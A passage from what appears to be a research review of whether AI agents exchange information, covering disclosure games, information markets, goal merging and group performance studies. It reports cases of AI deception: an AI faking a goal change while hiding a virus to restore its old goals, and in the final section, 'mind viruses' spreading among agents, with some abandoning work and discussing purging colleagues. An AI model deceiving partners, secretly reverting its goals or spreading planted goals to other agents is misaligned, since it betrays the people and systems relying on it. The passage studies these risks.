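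An agent in this position discloses what it knows because silence would look bad, but it might prefer that nobody could check its claims. Miller and colleagues describe an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the fields if they can't tell which it is. If everyone knows the AI can't lie, it will announce strength whenever it can, so silence reveals weakness and it loses the castle half of the time. If everyone knows it can lie, its words carry no information and the attackers always raid. The AI does better when everyone knows it can lie if a raid harms it less than half as much as losing the castle.

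Unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly. If publishing a record costs 0.1 on the durability scale, senders below 0.2 keep quiet and the receiver correctly values silence at 0.1. Unravelling can also fail when the receiver doesn't know whether the sender has any evidence, since the ageing agent may never have tested that material. *Paying to Know* (2026), a position paper on shopping by software agents, predicts that sellers whose products withstand scrutiny can safely reveal more about them. It also lists strategically withholding unfavourable evidence as a risk it leaves unsolved.

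### Selling information

A sale at any price between 2 and 10 would reward the sender and still leave the buyer better off, but sales of information often fail. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained that a buyer can't know what information is worth until he has it, and by then "he has in effect acquired it without cost". After a sale, the buyer can also copy the information for next to nothing and compete with the seller. Arrow added that once information exists, giving it away is best for everyone together, at least if passing it on costs nothing, but then nobody earns anything by producing it.

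Arrow suggested that a buyer might rely on the average value of similar information it bought in the past. Doing so can drive good sellers out of the market. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) describes a planning agent that hires another agent from a public directory to summarise clauses in a contract. The planning agent can't tell how reliable the other agent is, so it will pay only for average quality. Better agents then withdraw because the price is too low, which lowers the average quality and then the price again. The economist George Akerlof described this pattern in the market for used cars. The usual remedies are costly signals that a bad seller would not send, tests that the buyer designs, and reputation.

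Software agents may have another remedy, because they can read something and then forget it. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated marketplace where language-model agents buy passages from 725 research papers. A buyer agent posts a question and a budget, and sellers respond with priced offers that contain the full text. The buyer reads the offers and pays for the ones it wants, and the marketplace erases the rest from the buyer's memory. When GPT-4 could read the passages instead of only their titles, it was about 17% more likely to buy just the passage that answered the question. When a Llama 2 agent couldn't inspect passages before buying, spending more than about $50 in the market's credits didn't improve its answers further.

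In that experiment, the marketplace made agents forget the information. Elsewhere, an agent could keep a hidden copy, so the seller needs proof that the agent deleted it. Most proposals rely on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The environment can also issue an attestation, a cryptographic certificate that identifies the program running inside it.

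*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models how the protected area would change the bargain between an inventor and an investor. The inventor has an idea worth ω to the investor, but could earn only a fraction α of that by developing it alone. Without protection, the investor can use anything the inventor reveals and pay nothing, so the inventor reveals nothing. Inside the protected area, the two sides' agents can discuss the whole idea, and the program deletes everything unless they agree on a deal. If they split the gains from the deal evenly, the inventor receives a share (1 + α)/2 of ω. For an idea worth 100 to the investor that would earn the inventor 40 alone, the price is 70 and the investor keeps 30.

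The hardware has to be secure enough for the secret. Stephenson and colleagues propose to divide the secret among several providers, so that *k* of them would have to collude to read it. If each breach has a probability *p* of detection and each colluder then pays a penalty *C*, the arrangement is safe for secrets worth up to

*k* × (1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*)/(1 − *p*)*ᵏ* × *C*.

With three colluders and a 50% chance of detecting each breach, that is 21 times the penalty. The inventor of a more valuable idea can still safely reveal part of it.

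Schlegel and Sun extend the idea to the seller. A seller that verifiably forgets the information after the sale cannot resell it to the buyer's rivals. They acknowledge that attackers have extracted secrets from such hardware by measuring its timing and memory use. Forgetting can also undermine reputation, because a buyer that erases every offer it rejects loses the evidence that a seller's goods were poor, unless the protocol lets it keep a rating.

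An agent must also recognize when it is in a protected environment, and a language model can judge this only from its input. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, gave ten models the inventor's role and simulated the security check. A failed check made all ten reveal less, but a passed check made only seven reveal more. The scheme depends on agents responding to proof of safety, and so far the models respond to it less consistently than to signs of danger.

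Even if the buyer can inspect information perfectly and forget it perfectly, the seller can still choose what to show. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which a buyer wants to forecast an event and initially thinks it has a 10% chance. The seller knows a striking fact that would raise the estimate to 40%, and some context that would bring it back down to 20%. The buyer's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happens. After inspecting the striking fact alone, the buyer expects it to improve this score by about 0.31. With the context added, the expected improvement is only about 0.04, so a seller whose payment depends on the buyer's valuation will leave the context out. But if the true chance given everything the seller knows is 20%, a buyer that forecasts 40% will on average score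 about 0.05 worse than if it had kept its original estimate of 10%.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's remedy is to let other sellers offer the missing context. The buyer's agent can inspect and buy this context before it decides whether to buy the striking fact, and it must still remember the context when it makes its final decision. In their example, an agent learns that raw legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. The best meal is boiled legumes, because boiling removes the toxins. If the agent uses the fact about boiling only to decide what information to buy, and then forgets it, it eats rice. The method widens the market for information, but it works only if somebody has the missing context and a motive to sell it, so there is no guarantee that everything relevant will be offered.

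### Merging goals and inspecting code

Advanced AIs might avoid many of these problems by removing the conflict of interest. The computer engineer Wei Dai argues in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs will probably coordinate far more easily than humans do, for example by combining their utility functions and becoming one agent. The cheap-talk example gives an idea of what this could be worth. Suppose the two battery agents adopt a compromise goal, an order exactly 0.05 above the durability. The ageing agent then has no reason to exaggerate and can report the exact number. The average losses below use each agent's original goal:

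| Arrangement, with a bias of 0.1 | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| Cheap talk with two messages | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Sender bound to tell the exact truth | 0 | 0.010 |
| Both adopt the compromise goal | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

Both agents do far better with merged goals than with cheap talk. The sender would also gain from committing to honesty without merging goals. This fits Miller and colleagues' argument that an AI could benefit from visibly changing its utility function so that breaking its word becomes painful to it. They expect an AI to do this only if it cares how others treat it and others can at least partly observe its goals. An AI far more powerful than everyone around it would have little reason to do so.

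Each agent would do better still if it only appeared to change its goal. Once the conductivity agent hears the exact durability, it would best serve its old goal by ordering that amount and no more. If the ageing agent suspects that the conductivity agent still has its old goal, it has reason to exaggerate again. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that really does change its goals but first hides a virus near its code to change them back later. They predict that many AIs would therefore converge on the intermediate goals of making their goal changes credible and guarding against hidden reversions. The first is close to a convergent goal of communication, though the information communicated is evidence about the agents themselves.

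Merging also conflicts with goal-content integrity, one of the five goals on Bostrom's list. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants only paperclips and agrees with a partner to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. A powerful newcomer that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war. Given their new goals, both do best by giving in and adopting the newcomer's preferences, so the first AI ends up opposed to the only thing it originally wanted. It could have protected itself with a clause forbidding any later change that conflicts with its original goal, but partners might trust it less if its old goals still constrained it.

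In theory, agents could read each other's code instead of relying on trust. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how agents could commit to programs that read one another before acting. For example, a program might send its data only if the other program's text is identical to its own. Two agents that run this program will exchange data even if they meet only once, because any attempt to cheat changes the text. Schlegel and Sun point out that this fails when an agent can't fully inspect the other's code or when the other can alter it after the inspection. Both problems are serious for language-model agents, because their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, from which nobody can yet reliably read a goal, and on instructions that an operator can replace between messages.

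Inspection can also bring back Arrow's problem. A model's parameters contain much of what it knows, so an agent that opens them to prove its good faith may give away the information it hoped to trade. Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs could submit their code to a program that reveals only their utility functions. A trusted execution environment could host such a program, but someone would first have to write it, and Dai's post does not explain how the checking would work. The agents would also have to agree on how much weight each side's goals receive in the merger. An agent that could do well alone can demand more, so each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Until the merger is complete, the other has to treat unproven claims of strength as cheap talk.

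## Whether communicating agents outcompete isolated ones

The other half of the claim is that agents that communicate will outcompete agents that don't, whatever either kind wanted at the start. The argument is that exchange spreads each agent's discoveries through its group, so groups that exchange information improve faster than groups that don't. The groups that improve faster would then win more money, computing power and customers. If this continued for long enough, most of the agents still running would belong to groups that communicate.

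The argument compares whole groups, but agents also compete with members of their own group. Suppose five agents share a message board, and posting a discovery lowers the poster's payoff by 2 but raises every other member's by 10. If all five post, each gets 40 − 2 = 38 per round, whereas if none post, they get nothing. But if one agent reads without posting, it gets 40 and the other four get 28 each. Competition between groups therefore favours posting, while competition within a group favours reading without posting. Unless groups can exclude silent readers, or succeed and fail as wholes, the agents that survive may be those that read without posting.

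### How a small group loses skills

The best-known model of how exchange affects a group's progress comes from anthropology. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Joseph Henrich (2004) tried to explain why the people of Tasmania kept some skills but lost others, such as making bone tools, after rising seas cut the island off from Australia at the end of the last ice age.

In his model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the one before. Most fall short, and the typical learner ends up worse than the expert by an amount α. Results vary by an amount β, though, so a few learners get lucky or find an improvement and surpass the expert. In a population of *N* learners, average skill changes in each generation by

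−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

The second term measures how much better the best of *N* learners is likely to do than the typical one. The 0.577 is Euler's constant, which comes from the distribution Henrich uses for learners' results. In a larger population, the best learner is better, and the next generation copies that person.

Whether skill grows or shrinks depends on population size and on the ratio α/β, which is higher for skills that are hard to copy. With a ratio of 7, skill stays constant at about 615 people. Two separate islands of 400 people would each lose 0.43β of skill per generation, but if people could learn from those on the other island, the combined 800 would gain 0.26β. With a ratio of 4, about 31 people would be enough to maintain the skill. An isolated population can therefore keep its simple skills while losing its complex ones. The textbook chapter *Demography* presents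 this contrast as the model's main result.

Anthropologists and archaeologists dispute whether real populations work this way. The model assumes that every learner can find and copy the population's best expert. If children mostly learn from their parents instead, as they do in many small societies, population size may matter far less. *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, a critique of Henrich's use of the Tasmanian case, argues that models of this type contradict the evidence from hunter-gatherer groups. But in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more tools and more complex ones, as the model predicts. They acknowledged that earlier tests had conflicted. Better tools can also feed more people, so the correlation does not show whether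 population size affects tools or the reverse.

For AI agents, the most important difference is that software can copy a file without error. For any knowledge that agents can write down, α is close to zero, so an isolated agent keeps improving, by 0.577β per round, but falls behind connected groups. A group of 100 improves by 5.2β per round and a group of 10,000 by 9.8β, so making the group a hundred times larger less than doubles its rate of improvement. Henrich's threshold applies to AI agents only for know-how that they can't record and pass on intact.

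### Copying that leaves the average unchanged

Information exchange can also spread through a population without helping it. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed this in 1988 with a model of agents that either learn for themselves or copy others.

Suppose an agent gains 10 points for the right behaviour but loses 4 working it out alone, so an agent that learns for itself ends up with 6. A copier avoids that loss by imitating a random member of the previous generation. Between generations, the environment has a 10% chance of changing, which makes all the old behaviours worthless. When copiers are rare, nearly everyone they imitate has worked out the right answer, so they average about 9 points and become more common. As they do, they increasingly copy one another and pass on outdated answers.

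Copiers stop spreading once they earn no more than the others, which happens when they are right 60% of the time. If *x* is the share of agents that learn for themselves, a copier's chance *q* of being right satisfies

*q* = 0.9 × (*x* + (1 − *x*)*q*),

and setting *q* = 0.6 gives *x* = 1/6. Five out of six agents are now copiers, yet the average agent earns 6, exactly as it would if nobody copied. Competition has filled the population with agents that learn from others, but the population is no better off than an isolated one.

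The result depends on agents copying behaviours without checking that they work. Suppose instead that each agent can test a copied behaviour without penalty and work out a new one if it fails. The copied behaviour works nine times out of ten, earning the agent 10. Otherwise the agent earns 6, so the average is 9.6. Exchange benefits the whole population in this case, because agents no longer pass on behaviours that have stopped working.

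In 2010, Luke Rendell and colleagues reported a computer tournament that tested many more ways of combining copying with individual learning. Entrants submitted 104 strategies for an environment with 100 possible behaviours, whose payoffs changed over time. In each round, an agent could try a new behaviour, observe what others were doing, or use a behaviour it already knew to earn its payoff. The winning strategy learned almost entirely by observing others and gave less weight to older information. Observation worked well because agents tended to use the best behaviour they knew, so observers saw good behaviours rather than a random sample.

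The tournament is good evidence that competition favours agents that learn from others, but not that it favours agents that tell others what they know. Agents in the tournament revealed what they knew by using it and could not hide it, whereas a battery company that keeps its test results on its own servers reveals much less.

### Predators with a message board

*Talking Helps* (Jim and Giles, 2000) compared agents that could send messages with agents that could not. Four predators had to surround a prey that moved as fast as they did, on a 30-by-30 grid whose opposite edges were connected. Each predator could sense roughly where the prey was but could not see the other predators, so they often blocked one another. In the tests with messages, each predator posted a string of binary digits on a shared message board at every step and read what all four had posted. The strings were one digit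 long in some tests and two in others.

A genetic algorithm produced the predators' strategies. It tested each strategy in 100 chases, kept the more successful ones, and combined them with occasional random changes to make the next generation. The evolved communicating predators caught the prey in every trial, and longer strings led to faster captures. One digit was enough against a prey that moved at random, while a second digit helped against a prey that kept running in a straight line, which earlier researchers had found very hard to catch.

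Communication also made good strategies harder to find. Each strategy is a table that lists a move and a message for every combination of what the predator senses and what the board shows. The table takes 64 bits without messages, 1,536 bits with one-digit messages, and 32,768 bits with two-digit messages. Evolution took more generations as the table grew. Jim and Giles saved time by letting predators evolve a one-digit language first and then adding the second digit.

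These results support the idea that exchanging information makes a group more effective, but the experiment left out the conflicts of interest that make exchange difficult. All four predators used the same strategy and succeeded or failed together, so none of them could gain by staying silent. The silent and communicating teams also evolved in separate populations and never competed with each other. In later experiments, robots that competed with one another for food evolved to hide information.

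### Groups of language models on equal budgets

Groups of language-model agents often do better than single agents simply because they use more computing power. In a fair test, where both have the same computing budget, the advantage often disappears.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use the data processing inequality from information theory to explain why a single agent can match or outperform a group. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single agent has in front of it, and *M* the messages a group of agents writes based on *C*. Processing data cannot add information about the answer, so the mutual information between *Y* and *M* is never greater than that between *Y* and *C*. An ideal reader of *C* will therefore do at least as well as a group that relies on *M*.

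One study compared single agents with groups of agents on questions that require combining several facts, using models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 families. It tested five kinds of groups, including debates and teams that divided up the work, and gave each group the same total number of reasoning tokens as a single agent. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, some groups did better. At every larger budget, the single agent came first or was statistically tied for first. With 500 tokens, for example, it averaged 39.0% correct, compared with 38.0% for debate, the best group design.

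Tran and Kiela note that real models can miss information in long or noisy inputs, so a group that filters the material well could still outperform a single agent. Their comparison also assumes that the single agent already has all the information, whereas each battery agent lacks records that the other has. The result does suggest that one agent with access to both companies' records might replace their exchange, since it would not need a partner.

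The effect of working in groups also varies greatly between tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents, with equal computing budgets. On financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate parts, a group with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the ones before, every kind of group did at least 39% worse than a single agent, including those whose agents exchanged messages. The worst group did 70% worse, but its agents did not communicate, so its result is not evidence against communication.

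Kim and colleagues also found that additional agents tended to make results worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Coordination used part of the budget, and these tasks left less room for improvement. If this pattern holds for stronger models, agents may gain less from working together on any given task as they become more capable, although they will also take on harder tasks. The statistical model behind these findings explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, so it is a rough guide to new situations.

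Groups can also stop gaining from new members. In the early twentieth century the French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann reported that people pulling on a rope together each pull less hard than they would alone. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a similar loss in groups of language models with the formula

*R*(*N*) = 1/(1 + *c*(*N* − 1)*N*^(−β)),

where *R*(*N*) is the fraction of *N* agents that still count as independent contributors. The constants *c* and β describe how much the agents duplicate one another, and this β has no connection with Henrich's. If β is 0, the effective size of the group, *N* × *R*(*N*), can never exceed 1/*c*. With *c* = 0.25, for instance, 20 agents are worth about 3.5 independent ones, and no number of agents is worth more than 4. On maths problems with free-form answers, debate pushed β down to about 0. When agents corrected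 their own work without talking to peers, β was about 0.25, and larger groups went on gaining.

Even agents that hold different information may fail to benefit from it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports tests in which four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. Facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups of the strongest model, Mythos 5, chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The gap between groups and single agents narrows as models improve, so these failures may reflect the limits of current agents more than those of information exchange in general.

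### When shared discoveries add up

Groups do much better when their members can build on one another's progress. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave identical agents the same task and a shared log, with no leader or assigned roles. They told each agent to try a different approach, report what it found with evidence, and adopt another agent's approach only if it had measurably better results. They then compared the teams' results with the best result from agents that worked alone with the same resources per agent.

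| Task | Best result from independent agents | Communicating team |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 games solved, 3 agents | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 games solved, 5 agents | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| Packing shapes into a rectangle for 3 hours, score out of 1 | 0.883 | 0.945 |
| Smallest accurate digit classifier after 96 hours, 4 agents | 3,160 bytes | 1,957 bytes |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks solved, 2 agents | 62.4% | 60.7% |

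ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar grid games whose rules the player has to work out. Park and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 because newer models solve the games too easily to show much difference between conditions. They estimate that it would take 33 independent agents to match a team of five. The gains came from only four of the 25 games, but some were large. In one game, all 64 single agents failed, while teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. A single agent with five times the usual number of actions never got above 10%. On the packing task, the best of 20 teams of three beat the best of 60 single agents, which together used the same number of agent-hours.

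A simple model explains the advantage. Suppose a task has two stages. One agent needs 1 hour for the first stage and 9 for the second, and another needs 8 hours and then 2. Working alone, each takes 10 hours. If they share each stage's solution as soon as either finds it, they finish in 3. A team can therefore be fast overall without any one member being fast at every stage.

If *k* agents search independently for each step of an *m*-stage task and share what they find, they finish in *m*/(*k*λ) on average, where λ is the average rate at which each agent finds the next step. With ten stages that each take one agent an hour on average, five communicating agents need 2 hours on average, while the fastest of five isolated agents needs about 6.6.

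In the model, a team can also lose this advantage if communication leads its agents to copy one another's approach. They then search like a smaller number *g* of independent agents, so *g* replaces *k* in the formula. Five agents split between two approaches take 5 hours. If all five pursue the same approach, they take 10 hours and finish later than the fastest isolated agent. Identical AI models are prone to such duplication. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that were starting to build a game together gave their separate versions of the code exactly the same name.

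For sharing to help, agents also need a way to tell good ideas from bad ones. The games, the packing task and the classifier task all let agents measure their progress as they worked. Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done by typing commands, gives its official score only at the end, and communicating agents did no better on it than two separate attempts. The test was small, and the team could submit only one result while the independent pair had two chances. Still, the result fits the difference in Rogers' model between copying blindly and checking what is copied.

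Communicating agents also need enough resources to outperform isolated ones. In the classifier task, they were behind for about the first hour. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, five agents splitting one agent's normal allowance did worse than a single agent with the whole allowance. These results give some support to the claim about exchange, which concerns agents with resources to spare. But the experiments tested only whether exchange was useful, since Park and colleagues instructed the agents to communicate and all the agents had the same goal.

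Anthropic's own comparison was less clear. A group of 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws and found 266, using 27 million tokens. Independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, but could search only the core parts of each project. Within those parts, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods. Much of the group's higher total came from being free to choose where to look, so the result provides little evidence of how much the messages themselves helped.

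It is also unclear how far the gains continue as groups grow. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that groups building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight members, after which coordination work began to dominate. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), Anthropic tested teams of one to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks and found that larger teams scored higher, but with diminishing returns. In the agent organisations that *Avalon-M1* studied, code output grew more slowly than the number of agents, while the number of public messages grew faster.

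The largest group produced OpenAI's reported solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked at the same time and could message one another. But *Avalon-M1* notes that nobody tried the problem with a single agent, and that human researchers moved agents between problems and carried insights from one group to another. The case shows that a very large communicating group can produce an important result, but not how much the communication contributed.

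### From better results to survival

A group that makes discoveries faster still has to turn them into resources. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) describes a toy model in which a population of collaborating AI agents grows if it starts above a critical size and shrinks if it starts below, even though no individual agent becomes more capable. Henrich's threshold is similar, but it concerns growth in a population's skill rather than its size. The model assumes that larger groups are better at acquiring resources and that those resources don't run out, so it shows what would follow if exchange helped groups acquire resources, but not whether it does.

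For now, developers decide which agents survive by keeping designs that score well and dropping the others. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will increasingly train agents for teamwork instead of relying on elaborate instructions. If so, communicating agents will become common wherever teamwork improves results enough to justify the computing power it uses. Developers would still favour single agents for tasks like the planning problem in Kim and colleagues' study.

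Neither kind of selection requires agents to value communication. Jim and Giles's predators were tables of moves and messages with no represented goals, yet they came to depend on the message board. A language model trained in teams might likewise write to its teammates out of habit, and might continue when its messages no longer help anyone. Even if communicating agents outcompeted isolated ones, that would not show that they rank information exchange high among their goals.

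Competition might also favour copies of one agent over a community of different ones. The AI researcher Beren Millidge considered both possibilities in a talk at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025. He argued that competition tends to produce cooperation, because individuals become more powerful by forming groups than by remaining alone. He thinks human values such as friendship and fairness developed this way, and that many competing AIs could develop similar ones. For this to happen, the AIs would need to have roughly equal power, remember how others have behaved, gain from dealing with one another, and communicate well. Millidge expects AIs to communicate far better than humans do, since they could exchange internal states directly.

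His talk also gives a reason to doubt that many separate agents would remain. He suggests that ancient empires stopped growing partly because a pharaoh had to rely on generals who might want to be pharaoh themselves. An AI could send a copy of itself instead. Agents might also merge, and Millidge accepts that they could all eventually become a single mind. The parts of that mind would still need to exchange information. If it surrounded a star, signals would take minutes to cross it, so its parts would have to do much of their thinking separately. But the mind would have little need to trade information with outsiders or persuade them of anything.

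Millidge also points out that fierce competition among plankton has not produced one species that displaces all the others. When one species becomes common, others do better by specialising against it. Communicating agents could be limited in the same way. The more openly most agents share, the more a silent listener can gain, just as copiers in Rogers' model do best when they are rare. Competition could then lead to a lasting mixture of agents that share, agents that only listen, and perhaps some that do neither.

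A commenter on the published transcript replied that copying and strategic planning would win instead. An AI that acquires more chips can run more copies of itself, which can then go after more chips. Such an AI also has no need for values like friendship or curiosity, because it can work out when cooperating or exploring would serve its goals and do so only then. The commenter adds that even people with no special talent for strategy readily give up habits that have stopped helping them, such as a particular way of keeping a calendar. A capable AI could therefore abandon a partner as soon as the partnership was no longer useful.

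A commenter elsewhere in the thread largely agrees with this criticism. They still think many kinds of competition may lead to cooperation, but accept that this cooperation might not include humans or come with values we would recognise as good. The argument about copying and planning leads to the same conclusion about exchange as Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, in which an agent deals with others only while doing so yields more than the alternatives.

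Finally, an agent can fall behind without disappearing. By Henrich's account, the people of Tasmania lost some of their skills through isolation, yet they lived there for thousands of years after the land bridge vanished. Their survival came under threat when the British colonised the island in the nineteenth century. An isolated AI agent that controls and can defend its own power supply and hardware might similarly keep running while communicating agents elsewhere progressed faster. Competition would eliminate it only if one of those agents could take its resources, or if it had to earn money by selling to the same customers.

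## When security outweighs communication

An isolated agent that can defend its own hardware may fall behind other agents and still survive. Isolation may even be safer, because an agent that already has what it needs could have much to lose and little to gain by communicating. If so, abundant resources would make agents communicate less, contrary to the claim that well-resourced agents seek to exchange information.

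### The break-even rule

Suppose a message brings its sender a gain *g* if the receiver is friendly and a loss *L* if the receiver is hostile, while silence brings neither. If the sender thinks the receiver is hostile with probability *p*, it expects (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL* from sending. This is positive only when

*p* < *g*/(*g* + *L*).

With *g* = 1 and *L* = 1,000, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so an agent that believed 99.8% of strangers were friendly should still say nothing to them.

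Greater wealth can make communication less worthwhile. Suppose an agent values every doubling of its resources equally (logarithmic utility). A friendly receiver would give it 10 more units of resources, and a hostile one would destroy half of what it has. If the agent starts with 10 units, the gain and loss in utility are equal, so communicating is worthwhile only if the probability that the receiver is hostile is below 50%. That threshold falls to 1.4% with 1,000 units and about 0.014% with 100,000, because the utility lost by halving its resources stays the same while the utility gained from another 10 units shrinks.

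The result changes if the friendly receiver offers knowledge instead. A discovery that makes all of the agent's resources 1% more effective is worth as much to a rich agent as to a poor one, so the threshold is 1.4% at every level of wealth. Wealth can also reduce the loss, since a rich agent can maintain backups and defences, though it may attract more attackers. The security argument against communicating is therefore strong when the agent wants more resources, but much weaker when it wants knowledge that makes its existing resources more effective.

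### What sending reveals

A message, even a question, can reveal where its sender is, what it plans and what it lacks. If the conductivity agent asks how one particular material ages, the ageing agent can guess which material the other company is about to use.

Two experiments with simulated robots tested what happens when revealing something useful puts the sender at a disadvantage. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) put groups of ten robots in a three-metre-wide square arena with a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off the same red light, and robots could tell them apart only at very close range. Robots gained points near food and lost points near poison. They could also switch on a blue light visible to the others. The light used no energy, but it could attract other robots to the food, where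 only eight of the ten could feed at once.

The robots' behaviour evolved over 500 generations in 100 groups. The researchers varied whether the members of a group were genetically identical or unrelated, and whether the best groups or the best individuals reproduced. In three of the four combinations, robots with working lights did better than robots with disabled lights. When group members were identical and the best groups reproduced, the robots evolved to light up near food in 12 of 20 repetitions, and near poison as a warning in the other eight.

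The exception was unrelated robots selected as individuals. They evolved to light up far from the food, which lured competitors away from it, and their groups did worse than groups without lights. In 17 of the 20 repetitions, robots still tended to approach blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this attraction evolved early, when robots flashed at random and most of the light came from the crowd around the food, and that later robots exploited it.

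Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, measured how well the direction of the blue light predicted the direction of the food for these competing robots, on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure rose to 0.12 by generation 16, as robots got better at finding food and gathered there with their lights flashing. It then fell sharply, because robots that stayed dark near food attracted fewer competitors and left more offspring.

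The robots never stopped lighting up near food entirely, though. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never lit up there, but 11.2% did so more than half of the time they were near food. The behavior persists because the light becomes less informative as robots suppress it, so other robots respond to it less. A robot that does light up near food then attracts fewer competitors and loses less, and selection against the light becomes too weak to remove the mutations that keep bringing it back.

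When Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through the experiment, robots lit up near food a third less often, but their light remained just as informative. The robots had also become better foragers, so more of them gathered at the food, and their light still indicated where it was even though they flashed less often.

Like Jim and Giles's predators, these robots had no represented goals, so they show what competition selects for rather than what a planning agent would want. They also hid information because feeding places were scarce. A sufficiently resourced agent has less need to do that, and would hide information mainly for fear of attack. Its behaviour can still reveal what its messages don't, as the robots' behaviour did.

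An agent that wants to avoid exposure could listen without sending, but it can get some information only by asking, and its questions can reveal what it wants to know. Private information retrieval partly solves this problem by letting a reader fetch a record from a database without the database's owner learning which one. Encryption hides a message's content from eavesdroppers but not from the recipient, and an observer can often still see who wrote to whom, when, and how much.

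### Silence among unknown neighbours

The most extreme version of the argument, the Dark Forest hypothesis, comes from speculation about extraterrestrial life and is named after a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin. A civilisation that discovers another can't tell whether the other is peaceful, and exchanging messages could take centuries, during which the other might become dangerous. The safest choice seems to be to destroy it at once. Every civilisation can reason this way, so each hides, which would explain why we have detected no signals from any of them.

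Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examines the decision behind this story and notes that it also arises among autonomous agents on open networks. In this decision, an agent that wants to survive has located a neighbour and can strike it, collaborate with it, or do neither. Ten of the sixteen earlier treatments Dam reviews assume that the agent knows every potential participant.

In one of Dam's examples, the neighbour is certain to keep attacking. An agent that strikes can expect to be present for 2.63 of three time steps, compared with 1.91 if it holds back, so striking looks better. But an agent that neither side has noticed might punish whoever strikes and help whoever holds back. Dam proves that striking is guaranteed to remain the better choice only if the agent thinks the probability that some unseen agent will act is at most about 44.5%. The corresponding limit is below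 50% for every course of action, unless the agent knows that the alternatives would destroy it or makes further assumptions about who might be watching.

Korhonen and Yu had earlier argued informally that an attacker must consider witnesses it hasn't detected. If attackers have reason to hold back, speaking is less dangerous than the Dark Forest argument assumes. Dam's result isn't a reason to speak, however, because an unseen agent might also punish collaboration. It shows only that the Dark Forest argument's conclusion is no longer certain once agents other than the neighbour are taken into account.

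Silence has dangers too. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, whom Dam cites, argued in 2018 that a lack of communication could lead to war, because each side might attack only out of fear that the other was about to. Hiding may also fail, because an agent's equipment takes up space and gives off heat, so others can in principle detect it. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes the rival Berserker hypothesis, in which a civilisation sends out probes to find and destroy possible enemies, whether or not they have sent a signal.

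The break-even rule can take this into account. If a hostile receiver would have found the sender anyway nine times out of ten, sending adds only a tenth of the loss. With the earlier numbers, the threshold rises from about 0.1% to about 1%.

The lack of detected alien signals is also poor evidence that capable agents prefer silence. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) points out that such a preference would have to be extremely reliable to explain the lack of signals, because even a small share of exceptions would produce some we could detect. It also finds that, given how little we know about the origin of life and intelligence, it would not be at all surprising if humanity were alone in the galaxy, with no one else there to send signals.

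### Messages that harm the reader

Good's theorem shows that free information can't lower what an ideal agent expects to achieve, assuming that a message changes only the agent's beliefs. But a language model takes in data and instructions as the same kind of input, so a message can also change what the model is trying to do. If the changed model then writes to other agents, the damage can spread to them.

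*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily mind viruses spread among AI agents. A mind virus is an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. In one setting, six agents shared a programming project, and the researchers told one of them to spread a belief. Beliefs such as a love of whales could spread among agents built on any of the models tested. The belief that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents built on DeepSeek V3.2, a Qwen 3.5 model and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those built on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of the Gemini agents abandoned their work and discussed purging colleagues that hadn't joined them, although seriously harmful actions were rare.

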